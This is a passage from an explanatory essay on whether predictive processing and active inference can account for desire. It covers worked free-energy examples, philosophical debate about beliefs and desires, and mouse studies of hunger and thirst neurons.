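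A small example shows what the reply does. An agent can go to a dark room, where it always observes "dark", or to a kitchen, where it finds food with probability 0.7 and no food with probability 0.3. It has learned these probabilities and they are correct. If it wants its observations to be as predictable as possible, it compares the uncertainty of the two forecasts, which is the average surprise of an outcome under the forecast itself. For the dark room this is zero. For the kitchen it is

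−0.7 × ln 0.7 − 0.3 × ln 0.3 = 0.61 nats

The agent therefore chooses the dark room, as the critics feared.

Next, give the agent fixed preferences of 0.90 for food, 0.05 for no food and 0.05 for dark. It still has its accurate forecasts, but now it compares them with the preferences. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match:

divergence = sum over outcomes of forecast × ln (forecast ÷ preference)

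The dark room scores ln (1 ÷ 0.05) = 3.00. The kitchen scores 0.7 × ln (0.7 ÷ 0.90) + 0.3 × ln (0.3 ÷ 0.05) = 0.36. This agent leaves the dark room, even though it can predict everything that would happen there.

Finally, suppose the agent's preferences change with experience. After spending most of its life in the dark, its preferences have drifted to 0.05 for food, 0.05 for no food and 0.90 for dark. The agent now stays in the dark, although nothing else about it or the rooms has changed.

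| What the agent compares | Dark room | Kitchen | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of its learned forecasts | 0 | 0.61 | Dark room |
| Divergence from fixed preferences (food 0.90) | 3.00 | 0.36 | Kitchen |
| Divergence from preferences that have drifted (dark 0.90) | 0.11 | 2.38 | Dark room |

The formal reply is correct, since an agent that minimises surprise relative to a suitable model will not stay in a dark room. But this result depends entirely on the preferences in the model. Those preferences can't be the agent's forecasts, because in the dark room it forecasts darkness with complete confidence and still wants to leave. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* explains that a human phenotype does not expect a long stay in a dark room, although a bat might. "Expect" here has a wide sense that includes set points. In the strict sense of forecasting,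 a human who wakes up in a cave expects darkness as firmly as a bat does.

### Expected free energy, term by term

In current models, the comparison with preferences is one term in a longer score. The agent imagines carrying out a sequence of actions, works out the score for each future step, adds the steps up, and favours sequences with a low total. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, give the score for one step in a form that amounts to

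expected free energy = risk + ambiguity − novelty

Risk is the divergence between the states the agent predicts and the states it prefers. The dark room's 3.00 and the kitchen's 0.36 are risks.

Ambiguity is the uncertainty that would remain about the agent's observations if it knew what state it was in. In a well-lit kitchen, a full shelf looks full and an empty one looks empty, so the ambiguity is zero. If the light is so bad that a shelf looks full half the time whether it is full or empty, the ambiguity is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Other things being equal, the agent goes where ambiguity is lower.

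Novelty is the information that the agent expects to gain about how its world works. Torresan and colleagues use one term for what the agent learns about the link between states and observations, and another for what it learns about the effects of its actions. If the agent has found food on seven of ten visits to the kitchen, it expects to gain about 0.05 nats from one more visit. After a thousand visits with the same proportion, it expects to gain about 0.0005 nats from another. Since the score subtracts novelty, the agent will prefer an unfamiliar kitchen to a familiar one that is equally good. It loses interest in the static on an untuned television once it knows that the static is random, because it then has nothing more to learn. This is close to Demski's description of curiosity.

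Scoring whole sequences can also favour the woman leaving her rock. As a simple stand-in for risk, we can add up how far her body temperature is from 37 degrees at three points over the next hour. If she stays behind the rock, the errors are 2, 2 and 2, which total 6. If she walks to the hut, they might be 2.2, 1 and 0, which total 3.2, so walking scores better even though its first error is larger. But choosing this way requires her to compare imagined futures with a preference, as a planner does. Freezing a prediction would not have produced a planner, so Demski's objection to the simpler scheme still holds.

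### Does curiosity follow from minimising free energy?

Supporters of expected free energy see it as an advantage that curiosity follows from the same principle as everything else. They argue that an agent which minimises free energy has to believe that its future actions will also minimise it, because otherwise it would choose actions that violate the principle. So they conclude that the agent must choose plans with the lowest future free energy, which they identify with expected free energy.

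Millidge and colleagues question the identification. They wrote down what they consider the natural extension of free energy to the future. It keeps the ordinary formula, but averages over the observations that the agent expects under a plan and uses a model biased towards the outcomes it wants. They call this the free energy of the future. It uses the beliefs that the agent would hold after making the future observations, whereas expected free energy uses the beliefs it would hold before making them. The two quantities therefore differ by what the agent expects to learn:

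expected free energy = free energy of the future − expected information gain

In the toast example, the man's change of belief added 0.20 to the ordinary free energy. Changes of belief also add to the free energy of the future, so an agent that minimises this quantity pursues what it wants while learning as little as it can. An agent that minimises expected free energy seeks information, because the definition of expected free energy subtracts the information gain. Minimising free energy does not require this subtraction.

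The free energy of the future is an upper bound on expected surprise relative to the agent's preferences, so minimising it pushes that surprise down, as minimising ordinary free energy does in the present. Expected free energy usually lies below the expected surprise, so minimising it can widen the gap between the two.

Millidge and colleagues say that none of this makes expected free energy a bad objective for a simulated agent. They also limit their result to models that divide time into steps, and think a continuous version might still provide the missing derivation. For now, the result supports Demski's suspicion that an agent which only minimised prediction error would explore too little, since the designers of these models added the curiosity themselves.

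As a replacement, Millidge and colleagues propose the divergence between the future that the agent predicts and the future that it desires. This quantity includes a term for seeking information and has a clearer starting point. It also requires two models, one accurate and one biased towards the agent's preferences, which the agent tries to bring into agreement by acting.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) looks for a common basis for several formulations in the literature. Under one set of assumptions it recovers all of them, but nobody has yet justified expected free energy under those assumptions. They also restrict what an agent can prefer to observe. In the toast example, the smell occurs 80 per cent of the time when there is food and 10 per cent when there is not. No mixture of the two states would produce it 90 per cent of the time,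 so an agent whose preferences have to fit its model of the world could not have a preference of 0.90 for smelling toast. Under the other set of assumptions there is a justification, but it covers only two of the formulations.

### Preferences as utilities

A preference distribution looks unlike the rewards and utilities of economics and reinforcement learning, since it consists of probabilities that add up to one. But the two are easy to convert into each other. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, define an agent's preference for a state in terms of the reward it receives there:

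preference for a state = exp (β × reward) ÷ (sum of exp (β × reward) over all states)

The number β says how strongly the agent cares about the differences in reward. Taking logarithms gives

ln (preference) = β × reward − a constant

The constant is the same for every state, so it doesn't affect any choice. The logarithm of a preference is therefore a utility on a different scale.

The kitchen agent's preferences, for example, follow from a reward of 1 for food, a reward of 0 for each of the other two outcomes, and a β of 2.89. Since exp(2.89) is about 18 and exp(0) is 1, the exponentials sum to 18 + 1 + 1 = 20. The preferences are then 18 ÷ 20 = 0.90 for food and 1 ÷ 20 = 0.05 for each of the others. We could have described the agent as one that gets a point for food and nothing for anything else.

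The two descriptions can lead to different behaviour. Suppose the agent can choose between a restaurant that always has food and one that gives food 90 per cent of the time, no food 5 per cent of the time and darkness, when the power fails, the other 5 per cent. An agent that maximises reward picks the reliable restaurant. An agent that minimises divergence picks the other one, because its outcomes match the preferences exactly and the divergence is zero, compared with 0.11 for certain food. Taken literally, a preference distribution describes how often the agent wants each outcome, and this agent wants to go without food some of the time.

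The oddity disappears as β grows. Doubling β to 5.78 raises the preference for food to 0.994, and certain food then scores 0.01 while the unreliable restaurant scores 0.19. Da Costa and colleagues prove in general that, in the limit where β goes to infinity and the preference distribution covers only the best states, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie, the agent takes the one that leaves its future states most open and, where it can't observe those states directly, makes its observations most informative.

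Even in the limit, the standard version of active inference is guaranteed to choose the best action only when it plans one step ahead. It scores fixed sequences of actions, so it overlooks the chance to react to what happens along the way. Suppose an agent can use a vending machine that works six times out of ten or enter a corridor with two doors. A cook has put a meal behind one of the doors at random, and a sign inside the corridor shows which. The fixed sequences "corridor, then left door" and "corridor, then right door" each succeed half the time, so the vending machine looks best, although an agent that enters the corridor and follows the sign is certain to eat.

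A newer version called sophisticated inference solves this by working backwards from the last step. It first finds the best door for each thing the sign could show, then scores the corridor on the assumption that the agent will choose that door. Dynamic programming, the standard mathematical method for such problems, works the same way. Da Costa and colleagues show that in the same limit sophisticated inference finds the reward-maximising actions over any finite number of steps. Their proofs assume that the agent knows how its actions change the world, knows which states are rewarding, and infers its current state exactly. In practice, sophisticated inference usually relies on approximations, so how close it comes to the reward-maximising actions depends on how accurate those approximations are.

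Outside these conditions, with finite β and something left to learn, active inference predicts that an agent will explore and keep its options open in ways that a pure reward maximiser would not. People do both, as Da Costa and colleagues point out. But reinforcement learning agents with a bonus for exploring do too, so we can't tell from people's exploration which description is right.

### What the equivalence costs

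The formula for preferences can convert any list of rewards over a finite set of states. With β at 1, the earlier scores of 10, 7 and 2 for an evening walk, a film and tax returns become preferences of 0.952, 0.047 and 0.0003. An active inference agent can therefore pursue anything that a reward maximiser can. Some formulations do rule out certain preferences over observations because of how observations depend on states, regardless of whether those observations are worth wanting.

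The values are therefore in the preference distribution, which the mathematics does not specify. Torresan and colleagues write that the literature has largely overlooked how to specify it, and that many models treat the environment's reward signal as the observation the agent wants. Their tests in a simulated grid world suggest that the choice of distribution affects how well an agent performs and how much it learns.

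This is a considerable problem for anyone hoping to derive human values from a theory of the brain. Worley wanted to avoid inferring hidden utilities from behaviour. But if the logarithm of a preference is a utility, working out someone's preference distribution from their behaviour requires the same inference and the same normative assumptions. Philosophers can still disagree about whether such a distribution is a desire, but somebody has to supply the same amount of information either way.

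A theory of where preferences come from would reduce that amount. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* names two sources: natural selection, which might explain an aversion to low blood sugar or dehydration, and learning from experience. Bodily needs have more detailed models, such as homeostatic reinforcement learning, which derives reward from reducing a deviation from a bodily set point. The role of learning is less clear, because the equations allow an agent either to update its preference distribution, an option Da Costa and colleagues mention, or to keep it fixed.

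If the preferences of the prisoner in solitary confinement drift towards whatever he usually observes, he should grow content with his cell over the years, but if they are fixed, he should stay miserable. His continued misery would be evidence that a preference for company doesn't drift in this way, but only weak evidence about coffee, which many people dislike until they have drunk it for a while. Researchers have to test each preference separately to find out whether experience changes it, and in which direction.

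## Philosophical arguments on prediction and desire

Philosophers distinguished forecasts from set points long before anyone tried to explain both as predictions. They call this difference direction of fit. The usual illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose butter is on both the man's list and the detective's record, but the basket contains margarine. The detective should correct his record, but the shopper can't fix his mistake by crossing out "butter" on the list, because the mistake was in what he bought.

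Beliefs are like the detective's notes. If a belief doesn't match the world, the person ought to change the belief. Desires are like the list, because a mismatch is a reason to change the world. The Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, adds that beliefs alone never motivate anyone to act. For example, a woman may believe that pressing the switch will boil the kettle, but she won't press it unless she also wants something, such as tea.

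Junker and colleagues break the Humean theory into three claims: explaining why someone does one thing to bring about another takes both a belief and a desire, desires cannot be reduced to beliefs, and only desires have motivating force. They use "desire" broadly to cover approval, esteem and the judgement that an action is one's duty, as well as hunger and thirst. In this sense, someone who reluctantly keeps a promise because she thinks she ought to has a desire.

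Predictive processing seems to leave out desires. *Controlled optimism* (Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, 2020), a reply to Sun and Firestone, states that "there is no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) quotes this line and applies it to a hungry rat. On this view, the rat presses a lever because it expects to press it, and it expects to press it because it expects not to be hungry later. Friston and others call this picture of the mind a desert landscape because goals, drives and rewards have disappeared from it.

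Someone who rejects the Humean theory can still accept that there are two directions of fit. The two sides dispute whether one kind of state can have both, so that a person sometimes revises it and sometimes acts to make it true. Both sides call this state a "prediction", in the wide sense that includes set points.

### Whether a prediction can move anyone

Colin Klein, in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), argues that purely predictive models cannot account for motivation. He notes that people nearly always have several possible actions and have to rank them, which a forecast of what will happen does not do. A forecast can determine what a person does only if it already includes her own action, in the form "when conditions A, B and C hold, I will do D". Junker and colleagues explain that she would then need a long series of such conditional predictions, whereas an agent that represents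 probabilities and values separately can simply compare its options.

Suppose a woman's choice of drink depends on twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is late, whether she has a headache and whether somebody else is paying. She would need a prediction for each of the 1,048,576 possible combinations. If each condition simply makes a drink more or less appealing by a fixed amount, twenty numbers per drink are enough.

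A defender could reply that the brain calculates its predictions from a few numbers instead of looking them up in a list, which would solve the storage problem. But the numbers would then represent how much each condition adds to a drink's appeal, and a Humean would say that they express what the person values.

Klein concludes that the proposed solutions either fail to fit what animals do or require too much computation. In a footnote, he adds that on most versions of the theory, a person perceives what her brain currently predicts. Taken literally, this would mean that people act because they hallucinate having already reached the goal, which he considers absurd. He thinks it would be better for the brain to predict actions than goal states, because the agent could then perceive both its problem and its progress accurately.

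Sun and Firestone's (2020) objection started from the dark room problem, but it also concerns what a brain could plausibly do. In *Predictive Processing*, a short note supporting them, Klein (2020) describes the difficulty as a dilemma. The theory is attractive because it assumes so little. Each level of the brain passes only errors upwards, and there are no desires, drives or reward signals. But having so few components also makes it hard for the theory to explain ordinary facts about motivation.

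Klein adds an argument about speed. Suppose someone opens her front door and sees an elephant. The higher levels of her brain had predicted an empty living room, and they now receive only the error. If there are a thousand possibilities and the error signal shows only that a guess was wrong, she will need about 500 guesses on average, which would take too long for an animal that has to identify a lion. If the signal instead contains the complete difference between her guess and the elephant, it has to carry about as much information as the sight of the elephant itself, and sending the guess as well roughly doubles the total.

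Klein accepts that the trade-off sometimes favours prediction, as in the control of limb movements. His point about speed also applies only to a brain whose forward signals carry nothing but error. It counts against the view that sending only errors is an advantage in every part of the brain, but it does not show that desires exist.

### The revisability dilemma

In Klein (2021), *A Humean challenge to predictive coding*, the objection no longer depends on speed or storage. It begins with an observation by the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote that "Any values can go with any credences", where credences are degrees of belief. Two people can agree on every fact about a city and disagree about whether they want to live there. The argument that Klein builds on this, as Junker and colleagues present it, has four steps:

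1. A prediction can drive action only if the brain does not revise it to fit the facts. Otherwise the brain could remove the error by changing its mind.
2. People sometimes learn that what they used to do is no longer worth doing, so the states that drive action must be open to revision.
3. If the brain contains only predictions and revises them only by Bayes's rule, the same states have to meet both conditions.
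4. Such a theory can therefore explain action or the learning of values, but not both.

Klein gives the example of someone who drinks because she predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". When she learns that the water is contaminated, this prediction ought to change.

Suppose she bases the prediction on experience and has drunk tap water on 990 of the last 1,000 occasions when she was thirsty, which puts the prediction at 99 per cent. If she refuses the water once, the prediction falls to 98.9 per cent, and she would have to refuse it 980 times before it fell to 50 per cent. As long as the prediction determines what she does, she will keep drinking the water, so the refusals that would lower the prediction will be rare.

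She could revise the prediction faster by counting only the last ten occasions, but then ten thirsty hours on a mountain without water would reduce it to zero. When she got home, the prediction would no longer lead her to drink from the tap, although she would need water more than ever. If she revised it slowly enough to avoid this, she would keep drinking the tap water for too long after it was contaminated.

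It would help if the agent's expectation included an exception, such as "unless the water is contaminated, when I am thirsty, I drink water". But she would also need exceptions for water that belongs to somebody else, water she is saving for a child, and the hours before an operation. Junker and colleagues think it highly implausible that even simple animals have expectations with so many conditions, and that they are born with ones suited to nearly every situation. A Humean agent can adjust more easily. She changes her belief about the water in response to the evidence and comes to prefer bottled drinks to tap water, while her other beliefs can stay the same.

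The example is a weaker objection than it seems. The woman still wants to quench her thirst without falling ill, as she did before she heard about the contamination, and has only changed her mind about whether drinking from the tap will achieve that. A defender can therefore say that the predictions "I am not thirsty" and "I am not ill" stay fixed at the top of the hierarchy, while "I drink from the tap" is lower down and changes with the evidence.

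Klein's argument is stronger when a person's top-level desire changes. Some people who have never cared about babies become devoted to their own, and others lose interest in a career they had pursued for twenty years. If the top-level prediction was fixed, defenders of the theory have to explain what changed it. The cause could not have been evidence that the prediction was false, because the prediction had already persisted despite plenty of such evidence.

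### One state with two jobs

Yon and colleagues argue that one state cannot be both a belief and a desire at the same time. Suppose a man's hand is by his side and he wants it to be holding a mug. A single state can represent his hand as by his side or on the mug, but not both. Giving more precision to a prediction means giving less to the evidence against it, so his brain has to discount what it senses of the hand until the movement is complete, as in the earlier example of scratching a chin.

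People do not seem to stop monitoring their movements in this way. If a target moves while someone is reaching for it, they adjust their reach partway through. Yon and colleagues don't dispute that people achieve goals by reducing errors, and they accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires. They deny only that the distinction could be missing at every level.

The philosopher Alex Miller Tate has a reply to the problem about reaching. He is one of the defenders who accept that a prediction must be effectively unrevisable to drive action, and he argues that such predictions explain motivation better than rival theories do. He asks a theory of motivation to explain how a mental state does three things:

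- It initiates an action, which means that the person is bound to make an attempt as long as the state lasts. Seeing a ladder does not have this effect, but intending to climb it does.
- It guides the action by helping to determine which movements the person makes.
- It controls the action, so that the person can repeat it when the circumstances are somewhat different.

In Miller Tate's theory, a man reaching for his mug has an unrevisable prediction that the mug will be in his hand. Lower in the hierarchy, this divides into two kinds of prediction. His predictions about what his muscles and joints will feel are precise, so they override the evidence that his arm is still, and reflexes move it. His predictions about where the mug is are imprecise, so what he sees can easily correct them. If a colleague knocks the mug to the left, the man updates his estimate of its position and adjusts his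 reach, but he still predicts that he will hold it.

This is a good answer to the argument about visually guided reaching. Precision is still zero-sum within each sense, but the brain can discount sensations from the arm while relying on vision. However, Miller Tate's three conditions concern the intention that immediately precedes a movement. A theory could meet all of them without explaining why the man wants coffee. A theory also has to explain how an intention ends. If he notices a wasp in the mug, he will drop his plan at once, though the wasp gives him no reason to think his hand couldn't reach the mug.

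Yon and colleagues also cite clinical cases that are hard to describe if beliefs and desires are the same. Some people with drug addictions expect no pleasure from a drug but still feel a strong compulsion to take it, and the expectation and the compulsion seem to depend on different mechanisms. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel a strong urge to do things they believe will have no effect.

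A theory that contains only predictions can describe someone who feels driven to take a drug he does not expect to enjoy. He predicts that he will take it and that he will not enjoy it, and these two predictions do not contradict each other. But the evidence shows that what people expect to enjoy can differ from what they feel driven to do. To account for this, the theory needs at least two groups of predictions with different effects on behaviour, which largely restores the distinction it was meant to remove.

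### Desires as webs of priors

The philosopher Andy Clark, one of the theory's best-known defenders, was once unsure whether desires for play, novelty and pleasure were disguised predictions or whether the theory needed a separate account of value and cost. He raised the question in a 2015 blog post, *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind*, and left it open.

By 2020, in *Beyond desire?*, Clark had come to consider the worry about desire "fundamentally misplaced". He now holds that desires are webs of prior beliefs, some of which produce predictions that bring about action. On this view, a single kind of state plays the roles of both belief and desire. Junker and colleagues explain that these predictions are counterfactual, because they concern what the person would observe if she acted. The predictions differ in how far into the future they extend, and their relative precision determines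 how strongly each motivates her.

Suppose a woman wants to run a marathon in October. On Clark's account, her longest-term prediction is that she will finish it. This supports a prediction that she will run four times a week, which supports a prediction that she will have her shoes on by seven this morning. When the alarm goes off, this last prediction conflicts with the warmth of her bed, and she gets up if the prediction is precise enough. Her desire consists of all these predictions together, so no single one has to include every exception she would make.

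A web of predictions answers Klein better than a single fixed prediction does. The man with the wasp in his mug also predicts that he will not be stung, and if that prediction is the more precise of the two, he will put the mug down without needing a rule about wasps and mugs. Clark thinks this gives a richer picture of agency and choice than the division into beliefs and desires does.

But the explanation now depends heavily on precision, as does Van de Cruys and colleagues' reply to Sun and Firestone, which appeals to optimistic priors about novelty as well as bodily needs. Precision is supposed to measure reliability, but the marathon runner's prediction about her shoes may be unreliable, since she stayed in bed on three of the last five mornings. If it is still precise enough to get her up, its precision reflects how much the run matters to her.

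Junker and colleagues raise the related problem of what assigns precision to the right predictions at the right times. If the person assigns it as she sees fit, the theory has explained her choices by referring to another chooser inside her. If Bayes's rule assigns it, precision should follow the evidence, which favours the prediction that she will stay in bed, because she usually does.

Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, argue that feelings shift precision from one prediction to another as the situation changes. They call the predictions that take priority in the hierarchy "first priors". In their account, feelings reflect what the current situation means for an agent with these first priors. A thirsty walker will notice a stream before the view and experience the stream as inviting her to drink. If she then sees a dead sheep in the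 water, disgust makes the stream uninviting before she has thought about it.

This account doesn't need an inner chooser, and it fits the experience of desire more closely than talk of probabilities does. It also explains how a want can become more or less important while the first priors stay the same. It is less able to explain changes in the first priors themselves. If feelings show how well things are going relative to the first priors, they cannot also explain why someone has those priors and not others.

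*Born to Act*, a preprint, goes further in the same direction and calls the division between belief and desire unnecessary. It defines desire as an inference from a person's general affective state to how much confidence to place in particular plans. This implies that people with depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder in some sense desire their condition, even though they suffer from it. This is hard to accept of a man who washes his hands forty times a day and pays a therapist to help him stop. He may well want to wash, but the theory also has to account for his desire to be rid of the compulsion.

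### Optimistic and preference versions

Junker and colleagues argue that much of this dispute comes from treating two theories as one. The optimistic version relies on optimistic priors. The preference version, which dates from a 2015 paper by Friston and others, relies on expected free energy and a separate preference distribution. Both sides have assumed predictive processing must be anti-Humean, but Junker and colleagues think this is true only of the optimistic version.

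In the optimistic version, the agent must systematically expect its surroundings to be more favourable than they usually are. Such expectations can come from training, as they did in a 2009 simulation. The modellers first led an agent through the correct sequence of actions without letting it intervene. Once it had learned the sequence, they let it act, and it reached the goal by making its observations match what they had taught it.

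Models of the preference version usually keep three tables. Table A contains the probability of each observation in each state, table B contains the probability that each action will lead from one state to another, and table C contains the preference distribution. In an example from Junker and colleagues, an agent that prefers seeing red finds only blue. It updates table A and expects more blue, but table C stays the same, so it still prefers red, much as the agent in the dark room still preferred food.

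Junker and colleagues conclude that this agent has both a belief and a desire. Table C counts as the desire because the agent uses it to choose plans and doesn't revise it when it learns about the world. Some leading proponents disagree. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston write in a 2022 textbook that an agent's preference for a course of action is simply a belief about what it expects to do. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" is a technical term here for any probability distribution, and that such a distribution can have either direction of fit, depending on its role in the rest of the system. This seems right, since the shopper's list and the detective's notes can contain the same words and still differ in direction of fit.

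The preference version can also describe conflicts that are difficult for the optimistic version. Someone on a diet can infer that cake would satisfy some of her preferences and still choose a plan without it, whereas an optimistic agent would have to stubbornly predict that she won't eat the cake. An agent that has only predictions, all equally precise, also cannot break a tie between two equally attractive holidays. A defender could say that some hidden prior must have favoured the holiday she chose. But if her choice always shows which prior was strongest, she can never act against her strongest desire, and many philosophers think that people sometimes do.

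### Learning what to want

Storing an agent's preferences in a separate table from its beliefs does not make them desires if the agent updates both in the same way. In 2021, Sajid and colleagues simulated such an agent, which began without preferences, explored its surroundings, and then came to prefer whatever it had observed most often.

Junker and colleagues imagine the agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. Suppose there are four dishes and the agent starts with a count of one for each. Its preference for a dish is that dish's share of the total count, regardless of how the dish tastes. Over ten evenings the agent orders at random and eats spaghetti four times and each of the others twice. Its preference for spaghetti is now 5 out of 14, or 0.36, compared with 0.21 for each of the other dishes, and it begins to order spaghetti more often. If it then eats spaghetti thirty evenings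 in a row, the preference rises to 35 out of 44, or 0.80.

People can learn from one mouthful that they dislike a dish, and they can tire of one they have eaten for a month. In the simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than its goal learned to prefer the obstacles, as Sajid and colleagues acknowledge.

The rule also brings back Klein's dilemma. The agent's expectations and preferences both follow from what it has eaten, so they converge, and the agent would struggle to expect spaghetti while wanting risotto. To keep expectations and preferences apart, the agent needs a different rule for changing its preferences, such as the one in reinforcement learning, where values are learned from reward. Junker and colleagues think the preference version could use this rule, and that the only obstacle is the ambition to explain the whole mind by Bayesian updating.

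### How much the division settles

According to Junker and colleagues, supporters of predictive processing therefore have to choose between parsimony and completeness. They can keep a single kind of state and a single rule for revising it, and leave parts of motivation unexplained, or they can aim to explain all of motivation and accept states that work like desires.

This disagreement is about more than names. An agent that updates its preferred and expected outcomes by the same rule will behave differently from one that uses two rules when what it usually gets is not what it wants. A supporter could keep a separate table of preferred outcomes, update it by its own rule, and still call its contents beliefs, but the choice of name would not change how the agent behaves.

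Another response appeals to the free energy principle, a more general claim that any system which persists will appear to minimise free energy. Some of its supporters take it to show that there are no desires. Junker and colleagues argue that this follows if the principle describes the mechanism in every living thing and that mechanism excludes desires. But the principle may mean only that we can describe any such system as though it minimised free energy. On that reading, the mechanism could be anything, including one that contains desires.

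The second reading is more plausible, because the principle is supposed to cover oil drops as well as people. Klein similarly writes that the principle may avoid the dark room problem only as a highly idealised model that is literally false of real organisms. He also points out that an organism can exist without being well adapted. A change in the environment can make an animal sterile without killing it, and natural selection depends on reproduction as well as survival.

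Not all supporters of the free energy principle want to abandon the concept of desire. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer argued in 2022 that certain terms in the formula for expected free energy work just as desires do in folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by what they think and want. Junker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion but put more weight on how values are learned. *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain* separates everyday talk about beliefs and desires from the scientific theory that the mind contains such states, so researchers could revise the theory without giving up the talk. That people naturally speak of wanting things is therefore weak evidence about how many kinds of state the brain has.

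Junker and colleagues make a strong case about the structure of the models but show less about brains, since a modeller can keep preferences in a separate table whether or not neurons do anything similar. Yon and colleagues had already suggested in 2020 that models which look further ahead could restore the distinction, and said they would welcome this. It would mean accepting a real difference between animals, which make predictions about the future, and viruses, which don't.

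The preference version isn't complete yet either. Calling preferences desires doesn't explain where they come from, and neither does the mathematics.

A theory with only predictions offers one process behind everything a person does, as Worley first hoped. It can explain how a goal produces a movement and, with Clark's webs, how people give up one means for another. It has much more difficulty explaining how someone's deepest wants change. A theory with preferences can allow for such changes, but only because it includes desires again, and someone still has to find out what those desires are.

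In the preference version of the theory, finding the entries in a person's table of preferences, C, would not be enough to identify her values. An addict's craving and a wish to be honest could both be entries. The theory does not distinguish a desire she would gladly lose from one she endorses, so it would need an account of endorsement, perhaps in terms of preferences about her own preferences.

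Whether people have one updating rule or two is partly an empirical question. A single rule might be enough if an animal's desires always depend on what it has experienced. But rats deprived of salt appear to want it as soon as their bodies need it, before they have ever found it rewarding. If they do, counting past outcomes can't fully explain desire.

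## Animal experiments on need, reward and prediction

Experimenters can change an animal's bodily needs without changing what it has learned, and they can show it food without changing those needs. This lets them test whether a bodily goal works like a thermostat setting, a forecast, or a combination of the two. If hunger worked like a simple thermostat, the brain's hunger signal would stay high until food had made up the energy shortage.

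### Hunger neurons at the sight of food

Part of the hunger signal comes from AgRP neurons, a small group of cells named after a protein they make. They are in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, and become more active when the body runs short of energy. Stimulating them makes a full mouse eat voraciously, and silencing them makes a hungry mouse stop eating. For years, most researchers thought that these neurons responded to hormones and nutrients in the blood, and gradually became less active as the body absorbed a meal.

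Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, recorded the neurons in awake mice. They gave the neurons a protein that glows more brightly when they are active, and measured the glow through an optical fibre. After a night without food, ten mice each received a pellet of chow. The glow fell by 37 per cent within five minutes, and on average 96 per cent of the fall came before the first bite. A rubber stopper of about the same size had almost no effect.

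The mice were as short of energy as they had been a minute earlier, so the neurons' activity can't simply reflect the present shortage. Chen and colleagues propose that the activity changes in anticipation of the effect eating will have on it. Suppose a mouse's energy store is 20 units below its set point and it sees a pellet worth 15. A signal for the present shortage would stay at 20, while a signal for the shortage expected after the meal would drop to 5. If someone took the pellet away, the second signal should rise back to 20.

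When the experimenters took the chow away after two minutes, the activity recovered, but much more slowly than it had fallen. About 63 per cent of the fall took 15 seconds, and the same share of the recovery took 258 seconds. In another test, the mice could see and smell peanut butter in a container but could not eat it. The glow fell by 39 per cent in two minutes, somewhat less than for peanut butter they could reach. The smell alone lowered it by only 12 per cent, and that effect was gone within eight minutes.

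The brain revises its expectation of a meal when the food disappears, so that expectation is a prediction in the strict sense. The need for energy isn't a prediction in this sense, because losing a pellet doesn't change how much energy the body requires. In this case, the prediction helps the animal regulate a need.

However, the signal reflects more than a forecast of the shortage. Mice that had eaten as much as they liked did not respond to chow, but peanut butter still lowered the glow by 24 per cent. These mice had no shortage to make up, so the signal must also depend on how rich or tasty the food is.

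It is also unclear how neurons that fall quiet before a meal can make an animal eat it. Zachary Knight, who led the research, suggested to UCSF (2015) that the circuit mainly controls finding food, so a drug that acted on it might affect whether someone goes to the grocery store, not whether they take another bite. Chen and colleagues also considered that a minority of the neurons might become more active during a meal, which their method could miss because it measures a whole population at once. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* reports recordings from individual neurons, which showed slow changes that probably follow the body's energy balance and fast changes within minutes or seconds of food cues, eating and licking. In mice with free access to food, the firing of probable AgRP neurons also rose from morning to afternoon, when mice eat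 little, so higher firing does not always lead to a meal.

Two research groups disagree about whether the signal from AgRP neurons drives eating by being unpleasant or by making food more rewarding. In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, Betley and colleagues (2015) found that mice avoided having these neurons activated, and came to prefer flavours and places they had experienced while the experimenters suppressed the neurons. On this view, a mouse learns where to find food because food brings relief. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016), the experimenters stimulated the neurons before food was available and then stopped. When food arrived, the mice ate intensely for tens of minutes, and the experimenters concluded that the earlier activity had made food more rewarding.

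Worley's proposal requires something like the first result, because each of his controllers sends a bad signal when its error is high. The second result suggests that part of hunger's effect is to make food more attractive, which is different from making its absence unpleasant. Hunger could have both effects in the same animal, as most people know from experience.

Learned cues can also make an animal eat when it doesn't need food. In *Control of non-homeostatic feeding in sated mice using associative learning*, mice that had eaten in a particular place while hungry later ate more there even when full. The effect depended mainly on having found food there, not on having been hungry there. An animal that has learned the value of a place can behave this way, but a thermostat with a fixed setting cannot.

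### Thirst neurons and the first lick

The neurons that drive thirst also respond before the body's state changes, but fewer things affect them. Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, recorded from neurons in the subfornical organ, a small brain structure that monitors the blood. After a night without water, mice drank avidly, and the neurons' activity began to fall at the first lick. The mice stopped drinking just as this activity returned to its usual level. Five minutes after they got water back, their blood was still as concentrated as before.

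The neurons were also necessary for drinking. When the experimenters silenced them with light, dehydrated mice stopped drinking. The mice began again about two minutes after the light went off.

Unlike the hunger neurons, these neurons did not respond to the sight of water, or to cues that the mice had learned to associate with it. Several hundred licks at an empty bottle had no effect either. But a piece of cold metal in the mouth lowered their activity, and cold water lowered it more per lick than warm water. When mice drank very salty water, the activity first fell as it did with ordinary water, then rose again after about a minute. Eating raised the activity before the food had made the blood more concentrated.

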